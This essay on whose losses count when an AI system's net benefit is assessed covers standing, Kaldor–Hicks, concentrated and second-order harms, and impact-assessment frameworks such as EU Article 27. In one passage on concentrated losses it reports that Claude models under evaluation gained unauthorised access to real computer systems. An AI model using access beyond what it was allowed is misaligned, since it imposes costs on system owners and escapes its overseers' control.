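# Whose losses count when an AI system's net benefit is assessed

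## What a net-benefit claim adds up and whom it can miss

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems often decide whether a system is worth having by weighing the good it does against the harm, and go ahead if the good is larger. A hospital might accept that a diagnostic tool sends some healthy patients for needless biopsies, because it finds more tumours than doctors found alone. Governments have long used the same reasoning, called cost-benefit analysis, to judge roads, medicines and regulations.

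Net benefit is the sum of the counted gains from a decision minus the sum of the counted losses, compared with a stated baseline, which is what would have happened without the system. A net-benefit claim is a claim that this total is positive. The total can be positive because the system hurts few people or because the assessor did not count some of the harm.

Third parties, meaning people who do not supply, deploy or use the system, are the most likely to be left out of a net-benefit claim. They include people the system makes decisions about. The deployer, which is the organisation that puts the system to use, usually has good records of its own savings and much poorer records of what happens to everyone else.

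### What companies and governments promise

Google's *AI Principles* commits the company to developing and deploying AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks." The surrounding text mentions users, "people everywhere" and humanity, all as beneficiaries. It also refers to human rights and avoiding unfair bias, but it doesn't identify any group that might be left worse off so that others can gain.

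Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in principle counts everyone on Earth when it assesses net benefit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how it aims to make the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large." The company also publishes regular risk reports, each of which has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In August 2026 Webull carried a news story in which Anthropic maintained that its models still passed this "societal cost-benefit test." But the policy deals only with catastrophic risks, such as the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic handles other harms through its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. So the population includes a person who loses a job or a flat because of a model, but the policy doesn't cover that loss.

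The US government adopted a similar rule for its own use of AI in a 2020 executive order, which told federal agencies to look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks." That clause names no affected parties. Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, named some in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which tells agencies to assess any AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment must cover effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but its cost analysis need only summarise direct costs and expected savings. If an agency's system wrongly delays a family's benefit payment, the resulting rent arrears are not a direct cost to the agency and would have to be counted under another heading.

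### The tenant-screening example

Suppose a company sells landlords an AI system that screens 100,000 rental applications a year, replacing manual checks by staff. Landlords save £60 on each application. The system wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants whom landlords would previously have accepted, and each of them loses £3,000 through things such as extra weeks in temporary rooms, storage fees and missed work. Every applicant also spends longer filling in forms, which costs each of them £5 in time. Of the rejected households, 200 turn to their local councils, which house them at £2,500 each. The £3,000 is what a household loses after any help it receives, so the councils' bill is a separate loss.

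| Who gains or loses | Number | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords | 100,000 applications | +£60 | +£6.0m |
| Applicants wrongly rejected | 1,000 people | −£3,000 | −£3.0m |
| All applicants | 100,000 people | −£5 | −£0.5m |
| Councils | 200 households | −£2,500 | −£0.5m |
| Everyone together | | | +£2.0m |

These figures are made up, and the example assumes no other effects. The net benefit is £6.0m if only landlords count and £2.0m if everyone does. Both are positive, so the seller could truthfully claim a net benefit either way.

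### Four choices inside the sum

Written out, the calculation looks like this:

Net benefit = Σ wᵢ × (Vᵢ with the system − Vᵢ at the baseline)

Here *i* stands for each person or organisation in the count, *V* is the value of their situation, and Σ means "add up over all of them." The weight *w* is normally 1 for everybody. To use the formula, an assessor has to decide whom to include, what baseline to use, how to value each effect, and how to add the values together.

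A person has standing in an assessment if their gains and losses count in it. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance for appraising public spending and regulation, sets a clear official rule on this. Appraisers count effects on all UK residents, and they must look beyond their own organisation to households, businesses, charities and other public bodies. They do not count effects on visitors or potential residents. Exceptions include service personnel posted overseas and foreign aid, where appraisers count the recipient country's gains and losses.

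If 100 of the 1,000 wrongly rejected tenancy applicants were applying from abroad, as a student might before starting a course, they would be potential residents. Leaving them out under that rule would remove £0.3m of losses and raise the net benefit to about £2.3m, though nobody would be better off.

The UK government calls its baseline "business as usual" and has appraisers keep it in the detailed comparison as a benchmark, even though it may not meet the proposal's objectives. In the tenant example, business as usual is the old manual check.

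A different baseline can change the answer. Suppose a rival firm would have sold landlords an identical system anyway. Against that baseline, this system's net benefit is zero, because the rival's system would have produced the same savings and the same wrongful rejections. An assessor can use either baseline consistently, but it is a mistake to measure the landlords' savings against the manual checks and everyone else's losses against the rival's system. That counts all the gains and none of the losses, so the total returns to £6.0m, the same as if only landlords counted.

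AI companies face a version of this choice. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Its current policy also allows what the company calls marginal risk analysis, in which it argues that its own systems add relatively little to the risks other AI systems already pose. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

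That is a serious argument for the marginal baseline, but it is easy to abuse. Each of five developers could find that it adds little to the danger from the other four, while the danger from all five together is high. Anthropic has put some checks on the argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. When the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

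Money is convenient because it puts different effects on one scale, but some effects have no sensible price. The UK government asks appraisers to express effects in pounds where they can, in other numbers where they can't, and in words where no number is feasible. Appraisers usually put a price on wages and greenhouse gas emissions, but not on effects on national security.

The £3,000 per rejected applicant covers bills and lost earnings, but leaves out the humiliation of an unexplained refusal and a child's change of school. A switching value can show how much these omissions matter. It is the level an assumption would have to reach for the option to stop being worthwhile. With everything else fixed, the tenant-screening system breaks even when each wrongful rejection costs £5,000. So anyone who values the omitted harms at more than £2,000 per rejection should conclude that the system does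 more harm than good.

The gains should be tested the same way. If landlords saved £40 per application instead of £60, the whole £2.0m would be gone. British appraisers have to correct for optimism by raising their estimates of costs and lowering their estimates of benefits, because proposals tend to turn out worse than expected. A company selling its own system has reason to be at least as optimistic.

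Simply adding up gains and losses counts every pound equally, whoever gains or loses it. An assessor could instead apply distributional weights, which make a pound count for more when a poorer person gains or loses it. Without these weights, £3,000 saved by a property company cancels out £3,000 lost by a family in a hostel.

Adding up gains and losses also hides who receives them. A different screening system that gave each of the 100,000 applicants £20 and hurt nobody would also have a net benefit of £2.0m, so the total alone cannot distinguish the two systems. Robinson, Hammitt and Adler (2018), in *Assessing the Distribution of Impacts in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, recommend supplementing the total because benefit-cost analysis concentrates on aggregate net effects, while decision-makers also want to know who gains, who suffers and by how much. The UK government takes a similar approach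 to transfers, which are payments such as taxes, grants and fines for which the payer gets no good or service in return. Transfers cancel out in the national total, but appraisers must still show which groups end up better or worse off. The option with the best ratio of benefits to costs is not chosen automatically either, because the final judgement also depends on distribution, risk and effects that could not be priced.

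### Pareto improvements and the Kaldor–Hicks test

Economists distinguish two ways in which a change can count as an improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Such changes are hard to object to but very rare, because almost any new system or policy leaves somebody worse off. A rule that allowed only Pareto improvements would block nearly all of them.

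The Kaldor–Hicks test is looser. A change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually compensate them. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a version of the test in 1939.

The tenant-screening system passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because landlords gain £6.0m and could use £4.0m of it to compensate everyone else in full. Each wrongly rejected applicant would get £3,005, including £5 for their time, every other applicant would get £5, and the councils would get £0.5m. Landlords would keep £2.0m, or £20 per application. If landlords made these payments, and making them cost nothing, the system would be a Pareto improvement. If they keep the money, it passes only the Kaldor–Hicks test, and the 1,000 wrongly rejected applicants are each £3,005 poorer.

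When an assessor adds up money values without weights, a positive total amounts to passing the Kaldor–Hicks test. A claim that "the benefits exceed the costs" therefore means that the people who gain could afford to compensate the people who lose. The most common complaint against the test is that it doesn't require them to do so.

Arguments about AI and the whole economy often accept that some people will lose and focus on the total. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) argues that nearly every major technology has created winners and losers among workers and firms, and that AI will too. The relevant question, it argues, is whether the gains exceed the costs and whether institutions can manage the adjustment reasonably well. Zeytoon-Nejad notes that the answer was yes for most earlier technological revolutions, and expects the gains from AI to spread as adoption widens. That may well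 be right about the total, but the gains might not reach a displaced worker of fifty before retirement.

### Concentrated, diffuse and second-order losses

A concentrated loss is a large loss to each of a few people. The wrongly rejected applicants suffer one, since they are 1% of those who applied but bear three quarters of all the losses. AI systems can also impose concentrated losses on people who have never dealt with them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic was evaluating the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. Such an intrusion can be expensive to investigate and repair, and the owner of the system pays for it. That expense would be too small to notice if it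 were averaged over everyone who benefits from Claude.

A diffuse loss is a small loss to each of many people. No applicant is likely to complain about losing £5 worth of time, but 100,000 applicants together lose as much as the councils do. AI data centres provide a real example. They need a great deal of power, and supplying it can require new transmission lines and substations and raise prices, which may add a little to each household's bill. Anthropic has committed to covering the price increases and grid costs tied to its own data centres, and argues that the rest of the industry should do the same. To the extent that a company pays, the compensation in the Kaldor–Hicks test is no longer hypothetical.

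Second-order harm reaches someone through another person's or institution's response to the system. It can be concentrated or diffuse, because the term describes only how a loss reaches someone. Higher electricity bills are a diffuse second-order harm, since households pay more because power companies responded to new demand from data centres. Zeytoon-Nejad suggests that the workers most exposed to AI may be those who compete with other workers who have learned to use it. A translator could lose clients to a colleague who now works twice as fast and charges less, even if no client replaces a human with a machine.

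The councils' £0.5m is also second-order. The system rejects a family, the family asks the council for help, and the council pays for a room. The council never bought the software and may not know it exists. Its housing officers see more families in the queue but can't easily find out why a landlord turned them down.

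## Deciding whose losses may enter the count

Before measuring anything, the assessor has to decide who has standing, and that decision determines whether the councils' £0.5m appears in the total. The term comes from law, where a court hears a case only from someone with a recognised stake in it. Economists have argued about standing since the 1980s, mostly over roads, pollution and crime, and most of what they said applies to AI systems too.

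### The debate among economists

Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they counted. Their hard cases included foreigners, people living in a country illegally, criminals, future generations and nonhuman beings. They also distinguished several ways to have standing. A person may take part in the decision, or an assessor may count the person's preferences. If someone can't express preferences, an assessor may count their welfare, or a representative they didn't choose may speak for them. For example, an assessor of a tenant-screening system could count what a tenant would pay to avoid a wrongful rejection, even if nobody asked her whether landlords should use the system.

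Whittington and MacRae doubted that every case had an answer. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, looked for answers in the value assumptions behind the method, an approach that is useful only if people broadly accept those assumptions. Trumbull concluded that analysts should not ignore costs and benefits across a border, and suggested that neighbours who gain from a project could share its cost. Dobes (2017), in *A Cross-Border Perspective on ‘Standing’ in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, recounts the exchange that followed. Whittington and MacRae asked how far past the border an analyst should count effects, and Trumbull replied that a border does not in itself make effects on the other side irrelevant. That is fair, but it doesn't tell an analyst where to stop. A practical answer is to stop when the remaining effects are too small to change the verdict.

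Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, treated standing as a question of legal rights. Where the law is clear, the analyst follows it, and where it is unclear, the analyst calculates the result under each possible answer. Dobes objects that two results don't help a decision-maker choose which to accept, but they do show whether the dispute matters. If the total is positive in both cases, the decision-maker can go ahead without settling who has standing.

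Many analysts still don't decide whose gains and losses to count. Dobes found that the business case for a tram in Canberra counted extra income tax as a benefit to the local territory, though that tax goes to the federal government. When researchers asked Australian state officials whose time savings they would count on a new road from an airport, the officials always said everyone's, including visitors', because they couldn't tell the cars apart. Both practices inflate the benefits. An AI company would also inflate them if it counted savings for customers worldwide but losses only in its home country.

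### Count everyone affected

The simplest rule is to count everyone whose situation the decision changes. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle and use it to decide who should have a vote. Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, treats it as a principle about votes only, so counting losses this way extends it, but his reasoning also applies to losses. He argues that borders were once a good proxy for what matters morally, because people had their most frequent, certain and important dealings with those nearby. Borders are a much worse proxy now that governments and companies can easily affect people far away.

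The usual complaint about the all-affected principle is that it includes too many people. Goodin (2007) argued that who is affected often depends on which option wins, so everyone whom any option might affect should have a say. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, Lagerspetz (2015) argues that this gives everyone on Earth a potential interest in every decision, because any dollar or hour spent on one thing could have gone to something else. Goodin accepts this as an ideal, while Lagerspetz thinks it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the same worry about AI products open to the public, asking whether they make everyone a stakeholder.

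Including too many people does much less damage in a net-benefit calculation than in an election. Lagerspetz imagines a vote in which a thousand people have something at stake and a million have nothing at stake, so the million can outvote the thousand. In a net-benefit calculation, each of the million would add zero to the total. The calculation also compares the system with one stated baseline, so it leaves out people who would have gained only if the developer had spent its money on something else entirely.

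The sum can also include the size and likelihood of each effect. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray think the natural reading of the principle gives people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, though that is hard to arrange in an election. A sum automatically gives larger effects more weight. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether the principle covers actual, probable or possible effects. An assessor can cover all three by multiplying each loss by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing £1,000 counts as £10.

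Counting everyone affected is still difficult, because finding them all costs money and some people object to things that are none of their business, such as a neighbour's relationships. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* narrows the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. That may suit voting, but in the tenant-screening example it would leave out the £5 of time that each applicant loses, which adds up to £0.5m. It would be better to exclude all meddling preferences and keep small material losses.

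### Count those within a jurisdiction

Governments usually count only effects on their own residents, as the UK government does. Dobes's rationale is that the people who pay for a project through their taxes should be the ones whose benefits count. Otherwise, analysts might have to add up effects on the whole world. Dobes cites a leading textbook that applies the rule strictly to American factories causing acid rain in Canada. Analysts would count what US citizens would pay to reduce the acid rain in Canada, but not what Canadians would pay.

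The taxpayer argument is a much stronger reason to exclude benefits than losses. It explains why a town shouldn't build a bigger theatre for neighbours who won't contribute, but not why the town may ignore the noise that reaches them. The argument also fits AI companies badly, since their money comes from customers and investors in many countries.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it allows exceptions. According to Dobes, one guide includes foreigners when a treaty covers the issue or there is an accepted ethical reason to count them. Analysts in New South Wales reportedly give outsiders' benefits a weight of 40%. Applying that weight to the 100 tenancy applicants from abroad would reduce their counted losses from £0.3m to £0.12m, but it is hard to justify 40% over 60%. The ethical exception undermines most of the rule, because the assessor then needs another rule to decide which foreigners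 qualify. Counting only residents makes sense for a government spending its own budget, but it can't support a company's claim that its product benefits the world.

### Count those with rights or legal interests

Zerbe's approach excludes the value of stolen goods to a thief, and it also affects how the remaining losses are valued. In *The Assignment of Rights under Economic or Legal Uncertainty*, Zerbe (2023) explains that analysts measure gains and losses from a starting point set by law. An owner's loss is the least they would accept to give something up, while a non-owner's gain is the most they would pay to get it. The first amount is often three to twenty times the second.

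Zerbe illustrates this with a redwood forest that a nature lover values for its beauty and a company wants for timber. The nature lover would pay 200 to acquire the forest but would demand 1,000 to give it up. The timber company values it at 500 either way. If the nature lover owns the forest, the company's 500 is too little to buy it, and if the company owns it, the nature lover's 200 is too little. The legal owner keeps the forest in both cases, and the analyst calls both outcomes efficient.

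Using legal rights to decide whose losses count becomes alarming when the law is unjust. Where slavery is legal, enslaved people have no legal right to freedom, so their losses have no standing. Zerbe concedes in a footnote that the compensation due to slaveholders could then exceed what other people would pay for emancipation. In that case, emancipation would pass the test only if enslaved people's losses counted, but counting them assumes the answer to the question at issue. Zerbe concludes that this is a matter for ethics, not economics.

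An assessor could avoid the problem by relying on human rights instead of existing law. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) treats every individual as a rights-holder and focuses on those a project may harm. This resolves the slavery case, but it still leaves out people who lose something they had no human right to keep, such as a shopkeeper who loses a customer.

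### Count those who could reasonably object

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon offered this as a theory of right and wrong, but it also suggests that a loss should enter the count if the person who bears it could reasonably reject a principle that ignored it. This rule doesn't depend on where someone lives or what the law says. It can also protect people who can't attend a consultation, because they don't have to actually object.

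The word "reasonably" is hard to apply, because two assessors who disagree about whether a translator may complain of cheaper competition will also disagree about whether her objection is reasonable. Scanlon answers that people can compare reasons by asking how heavy the burden is on her and how heavy the burdens on others would be under a different principle. That still takes judgement, but the assessor has to give reasons that others can dispute. The seller of the screening system would have to give the councils a better reason for leaving their £0.5m out of a net-benefit claim than that they are not its customers.

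For companies, counting everyone affected is the best starting point, because their own claims usually imply it. A developer that promises benefits to "the world at large" can't then leave out foreigners or people without legal rights. The other three rules are more useful for testing particular exclusions.

### Losses from competition and lower prices

Economists leave many losses out of the count because somebody else gains the same amount. Suppose a translator does 100 jobs a year for a client at £200 each. A rival starts using AI, and the translator has to cut her price to £120 to keep the work. She loses £8,000 a year, which the client gains. She still does the same work, so nothing has changed in total. Economists call this a pecuniary effect, one that works only through prices, and treat it as a transfer.

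Almost every new business takes customers from an old one, so an assessor who counted only the old firm's losses would reject nearly all competition. Protecting incumbents can also be very expensive. *Apply the Job Impact Assessment Tool*, a guide from the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives the example of US tariffs meant to save jobs in the tyre industry in 2011, which cost American consumers about $0.9m per job saved.

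But the client's gain and the translator's loss cancel only if both are counted. A software seller who lists the client's £8,000 saving as a benefit and dismisses the translator's £8,000 loss as "just competition" has counted only one side of the transfer. A government makes the same mistake in reverse if it counts the losses of translators at home and ignores the savings of clients abroad.

The reasoning also fails when a price change leaves people or equipment idle. Suppose the client stops hiring the translator and uses AI at £20 per job, which is also what the AI costs to run. The client saves £18,000 a year and the translator loses £20,000 in fees. The total depends on what other work she finds.

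| Earnings from other work | Effect on translator | Effect on client | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £0 | +£18,000 | +£18,000 |
| £12,000 | −£8,000 | +£18,000 | +£10,000 |
| Nothing | −£20,000 | +£18,000 | −£2,000 |

These figures assume that her new work is worth what it pays, that she takes nobody else's job, and that free time has no value to her. An economist who expects her to find equally good work straight away has no loss to count. That expectation is much less plausible if the whole profession is shrinking.

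In a 1986 paper, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed more generally that price effects can change total welfare when markets are incomplete or people lack information. Translators, for example, can't buy insurance against their skills becoming obsolete. Market power can also reduce total welfare. If one AI company drives out its rivals and then charges far more than its costs, some customers will go without, and nobody gains what they lose. Even when one side gains exactly as much money as the other loses, the two cancel out only if a pound matters equally to both, which is a question about distributional weights.

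### Being worse off and being wronged

Theft also looks like a transfer. The economist Gary Becker (1968) noted that frauds and thefts superficially involve no true social cost, because criminals gain what victims lose. In a later lecture, he explained that theft does have a social cost, because criminals spend time and money on it without creating wealth. That cost is real, but it isn't most people's main objection to burglary, since they would object just as much if the burglar had found the door open.

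In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between harm as a setback to someone's interests, which leaves them worse off, and harm as a wrong, which violates their rights. He argued that, in deciding what the criminal law may forbid, only setbacks that are also wrongs should count as harms. A burglary victim suffers both, while a translator who loses a client to a fair competitor suffers only a setback. If a company secretly reads your medical file and nothing ever comes of it, you have suffered a wrong but perhaps no setback.

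Net benefit measures setbacks, because it adds up changes in people's situations. That nobody wronged the translator is therefore no reason to leave out her loss, though it may affect what anyone owes her. Secretly reading a medical file wrongs the patient but may not set them back, so it may never appear in the sum, however carefully the assessor measures. It needs a separate entry beside the total.

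### Seven disputed cases

The table shows who would have standing under each rule.

| Who loses | Everyone affected | Residents only | Rights or legal interests | Reasonable objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator who loses work | Yes | If resident | Not if competition is fair | Yes, but no veto |
| Fraudster caught by a detection system | Yes | If resident | Not for stolen money | Not for stolen money |
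| Writer whose text trained a model | Yes, if worse off | If resident | Depends on copyright law | Probably |
| News site that loses readers | Yes | If based there | Perhaps for copied text | Yes, if AI relies on its reporting |
| Data labeller abroad | Yes | No | Yes, for unpaid work | Yes |
| People not yet born | Disputed | Unclear | Mostly no | Yes, through a representative |
| Animals | If their welfare counts | Only if residents care | Mostly no | Disputed |

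Economists have disagreed about whether to count offenders' gains, such as a fraudster's takings. Suppose a bank's detection system costs £0.2m a year and prevents £1.0m of fraud. If the fraudsters' lost takings count, they cancel the victims' gain and the system has a net benefit of −£0.2m. Becker counted offenders' gains, and *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli, 2021) reviews the debate that followed. George Stigler saw no evidence that society values offenders' gains from murder or arson. David Friedman replied that economists who sort people into the deserving and the undeserving before counting are assuming their conclusions.

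Becker's point about wasted effort narrows the disagreement. If the fraudsters would have spent £0.9m worth of time and equipment on stealing the £1.0m, the system costs them only £0.1m, so the net benefit is £0.7m if their losses count and £0.8m if they don't.

An assessment that excludes the stolen money should still count a fraudster's other losses, such as being unable to receive wages after the bank closes their account. It should also count the losses of customers flagged by mistake, since they aren't fraudsters. Miceli also points out that the majority decides what counts as a crime, and that people sometimes break unjust laws on principle. If a detection system identified peaceful protesters in a country that bans protest, leaving out offenders' losses would hide the main thing wrong with the system.

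The writer's loss depends on who holds the right. Suppose a novelist would pay £100 to keep a book out of a training set but would want £2,000 to let it in. With 10,000 such writers, the loss is £20m if the law lets them refuse and £1m if it doesn't. This twentyfold gap is at the top of Zerbe's range, but even a threefold gap could change whether the system shows a net benefit. While the law is unsettled, the assessor should show both figures. Other workers are in a similar position. Partnership on AI's examples include the keystrokes and voice recordings of customer-service agents, which companies use to automate the agents' own work.

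An AI search tool that answers questions from a news site's articles takes readers from the site while depending on its reporting. The site's loss may therefore be more than ordinary competition, even though the site has no right to its readers. If it closes, people who never read it could also lose, for example because no reporter goes to council meetings any more. The AI company doesn't gain that reporting, so this part of the loss isn't a transfer. The European Commission's guide to appraising investment projects, which Dobes quotes, includes competitors among those a project may affect.

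Data labellers sort and tag the examples that AI systems learn from. They help supply the system, so they aren't third parties, but they are easy to leave out of the count. Partnership on AI describes unpredictable pay, long and irregular hours, and clients who unfairly reject finished work and don't pay for it. A labeller who would otherwise have no job might still be better off overall, and so be counted as a gain, even though a client who refuses to pay for good work has wronged them.

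A strict residents-only rule would leave out even more losses. Dobes shows that analysts could treat workers from across a border as free labour, since employing them doesn't use any of the home region's workforce. The analysis would still include their wages as a cost to the employer, but not the sleep lost by a labeller abroad who worked through the night.

People not yet born can't vote, complain or choose a representative. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. A common argument for this kind of view is that major decisions change who is born, and people who would never have lived without a decision can't say it left them worse off. Even if that is right, an assessor can compare how well future people would live under each option, whoever they turn out to be.

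Assessors can also shrink future people's losses without openly excluding them, by discounting later effects. Part of the discount often reflects only impatience. At 0.5% a year, impatience alone would reduce a £1,000 loss a century from now to about £607. *Forthcoming change*, an update to the UK's guidance on appraising transport projects, says that discounting for impatience is difficult to defend for projects lasting more than 50 years, and calls for an extra test with that part of the rate set to zero.

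Under a residents-only rule, animals count only if people care about them. *The Green Book*, for example, defines social value by effects on people's wellbeing. Suppose software lets a poultry farm keep more birds in each shed. The farmer's profit counts, and a neighbour's distress about the birds may count too, but the birds' own distress does not. Under Whittington and MacRae's categories, assessors could instead count the welfare of beings that can't express preferences. A hen's suffering has no agreed price, so the assessor may have to describe it in words and state how many birds it affects.

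### Recording an exclusion so that others can contest it

Every assessment leaves some losses out, if only because tracing them all would cost too much. People can challenge an exclusion only if they know about it and somebody has the power to reverse it. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, suggest four questions for testing any rule or policy on AI: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where can a person complain, and who has authority to correct it? An assessor can answer all four in a short entry. In the tenant-screening example, it might look like this:

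| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is left out | About 100 wrongly rejected applicants living abroad |
| Reason | The assessment counts UK residents only |
| Estimated loss | £0.3m |
| Effect on the result | Net benefit is £2.3m without them and £2.0m with them |
| Who decided | The lead assessor, by name, with the date |
| Where to object | A public address, open to applicants and groups acting for them |
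| Who can reverse it | A named reviewer outside the sales team, who must reply in writing within 30 days |

Giving both totals follows Zerbe's advice. To meet Dobes's objection, the assessor should also say which total is the main result and why. If nobody can estimate the missing loss, the assessor can give its switching value instead. For the applicants living abroad, that is £2.3m, or £23,000 each.

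People must be able to use a right to object in practice. Gaikwad and colleagues studied 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and looked closely at North Carolina. The state tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but disclaims any enforceable right in the same document, so a person whom an agency fails to notify cannot enforce the requirement. At the federal level, a 2024 memorandum required agencies to give notice and let people opt out. Vought's 2025 memorandum, which replaced it, kept appeals and human oversight but dropped both requirements, although an appeal is of little use to someone who doesn't know that AI was involved.

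Gaikwad and colleagues also compare the groups that a document names with the people who drafted it or gave evidence and call the difference the standing gap. An assessor can make the same comparison before publishing. If the assessment of the screening system discusses rejected applicants at length but only landlords took part, the assessor should record that too and ask some rejected applicants what the assessment is missing.

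## What the main impact-assessment frameworks require

An impact assessment is a documented procedure for identifying and judging a system's effects on people, usually before the system is used. It is an obvious place to record whose losses a net-benefit claim leaves out. Governments have required similar assessments for dams and motorways since the 1970s, and some now require them for AI.

The EU, Canada and the US each have a framework that is binding on certain deployers. International standards bodies, the Council of Europe and Partnership on AI have published voluntary ones. None of these six frameworks requires the assessor to add up everyone's gains and losses, so completing one doesn't establish a net benefit. A good assessment can still identify who stands to lose, which is information the calculation requires.

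### How the six frameworks work

The EU's AI Act requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. Under *Article 27*, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces, they must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often. They must also list the groups of people it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the national authority that enforces the Act.

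Many deployers of high-risk AI systems fall outside Article 27. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess most of the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education, policing and public benefits. Other companies need an assessment only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. For example, a supermarket that uses AI to sort job applications is using a high-risk system, but Article 27 doesn't require it to assess the effects on applicants' rights.

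Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire for federal departments that want to automate all or part of an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a visa. Each answer can add points for risk or for safeguards. The risk questions cover the stakes of the decision, the people affected, the data, and how easily the department could undo a mistake. The risk score places the system on one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements.

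Safeguards can lower a system's level, because a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for them gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system that scores 55% is at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. The reduction takes it below 50% and down to Level II, where software may decide alone. Consultation earns some of the points for safeguards, so it can help remove the requirement for a human decision even if a mistake would do just as much harm.

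The US framework is M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum to federal agencies from Russell Vought of the White House budget office (OMB). Its assessment rules apply to "high-impact" AI, such as AI that an agency relies on to decide people's access to housing. The agency must state the benefit it expects compared with its existing process, and document the potential impacts of both using the AI and not using it. Someone inside the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

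Agencies can avoid some of these requirements. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical operations, or would increase risks to safety or rights "overall." The word "overall" could allow an agency to trade one group's rights against another group's safety.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is guidance from two international standards bodies for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It recommends documenting the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuse, the people it affects directly or indirectly, and its benefits and harms. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires impact assessments from organisations that want certification, but they can use a method other than the one in ISO/IEC 42005.

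HUDERIA is a method for assessing the risks an AI system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was adopted in 2024 by the committee on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Assessors first analyse the context to decide how much further assessment the system needs. They then engage with stakeholders, assess the risks and write a plan to reduce them. They judge each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, whether those people could recover, and how likely it is.

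Partnership on AI's job impact tool deals only with work. Users look for signs of opportunity, such as higher productivity without extra strain, and signs of risk, such as software that takes over a job's core tasks. They then consider which workers would benefit and which would be harmed.

| Question | EU Article 27 | Canada | US M-25-21 | ISO/IEC 42005 | HUDERIA | Job impact tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
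| What triggers it? | Listed public-service uses, credit scoring, life and health insurance | Automated federal decisions | Federal AI behind significant decisions | Organisation's choice | Organisation's or government's choice | Organisation's choice |
| Whom must it name? | People and groups likely to be affected | People and communities the decision affects | The public, mainly through effects on their rights | People and groups affected, directly or indirectly | People whose rights are at risk | Workers |
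| Does it cover benefits? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not as its main concern | Yes |
| Can benefits offset harms? | No rule | Not in the score, but safeguards can lower it | An official decides | The organisation decides | Not as a simple trade | No formula |
| Does it show who gains and loses? | Lists groups at risk, not amounts | Partly | Not required | Recommended | Shows groups at risk | Yes, among workers |
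| Are affected people consulted? | Optional | Encouraged through points | Feedback "where appropriate" | Recommended | Yes, as a separate step | Recommended |
| What is published? | A summary, if the deployer is a public authority | The results | Lists of AI uses and summaries of waivers | No duty | No fixed duty | No duty |
| What follows from a bad result? | Plans for handling harm, but no automatic ban | Stricter safeguards and higher approval | An official accepts the risk or doesn't | The organisation decides | Reduce the risk or don't proceed | Redesign or reduce the harm |

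An assessment can name a group without showing what its members lose. An assessor of the tenant-screening system could correctly write "applicants" under Article 27, but a reader would not learn that 1% of applicants lose £3,005 each and the rest lose £5 each.

Consultation requirements are also easy to satisfy without hearing from the people who lose most. OMB's suggestions include public hearings, usability tests and a "Tell Us About Your Experience" sheet. People who have used a service can fill in such a sheet, but someone the AI turned away may not know that an AI was involved. Article 27 itself doesn't require consultation. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory way of doing the EU assessment, points to a recital in the Act's introduction that suggests involving stakeholders. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. *Towards a meaningful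 implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards."

### Whether benefits can make up for harms

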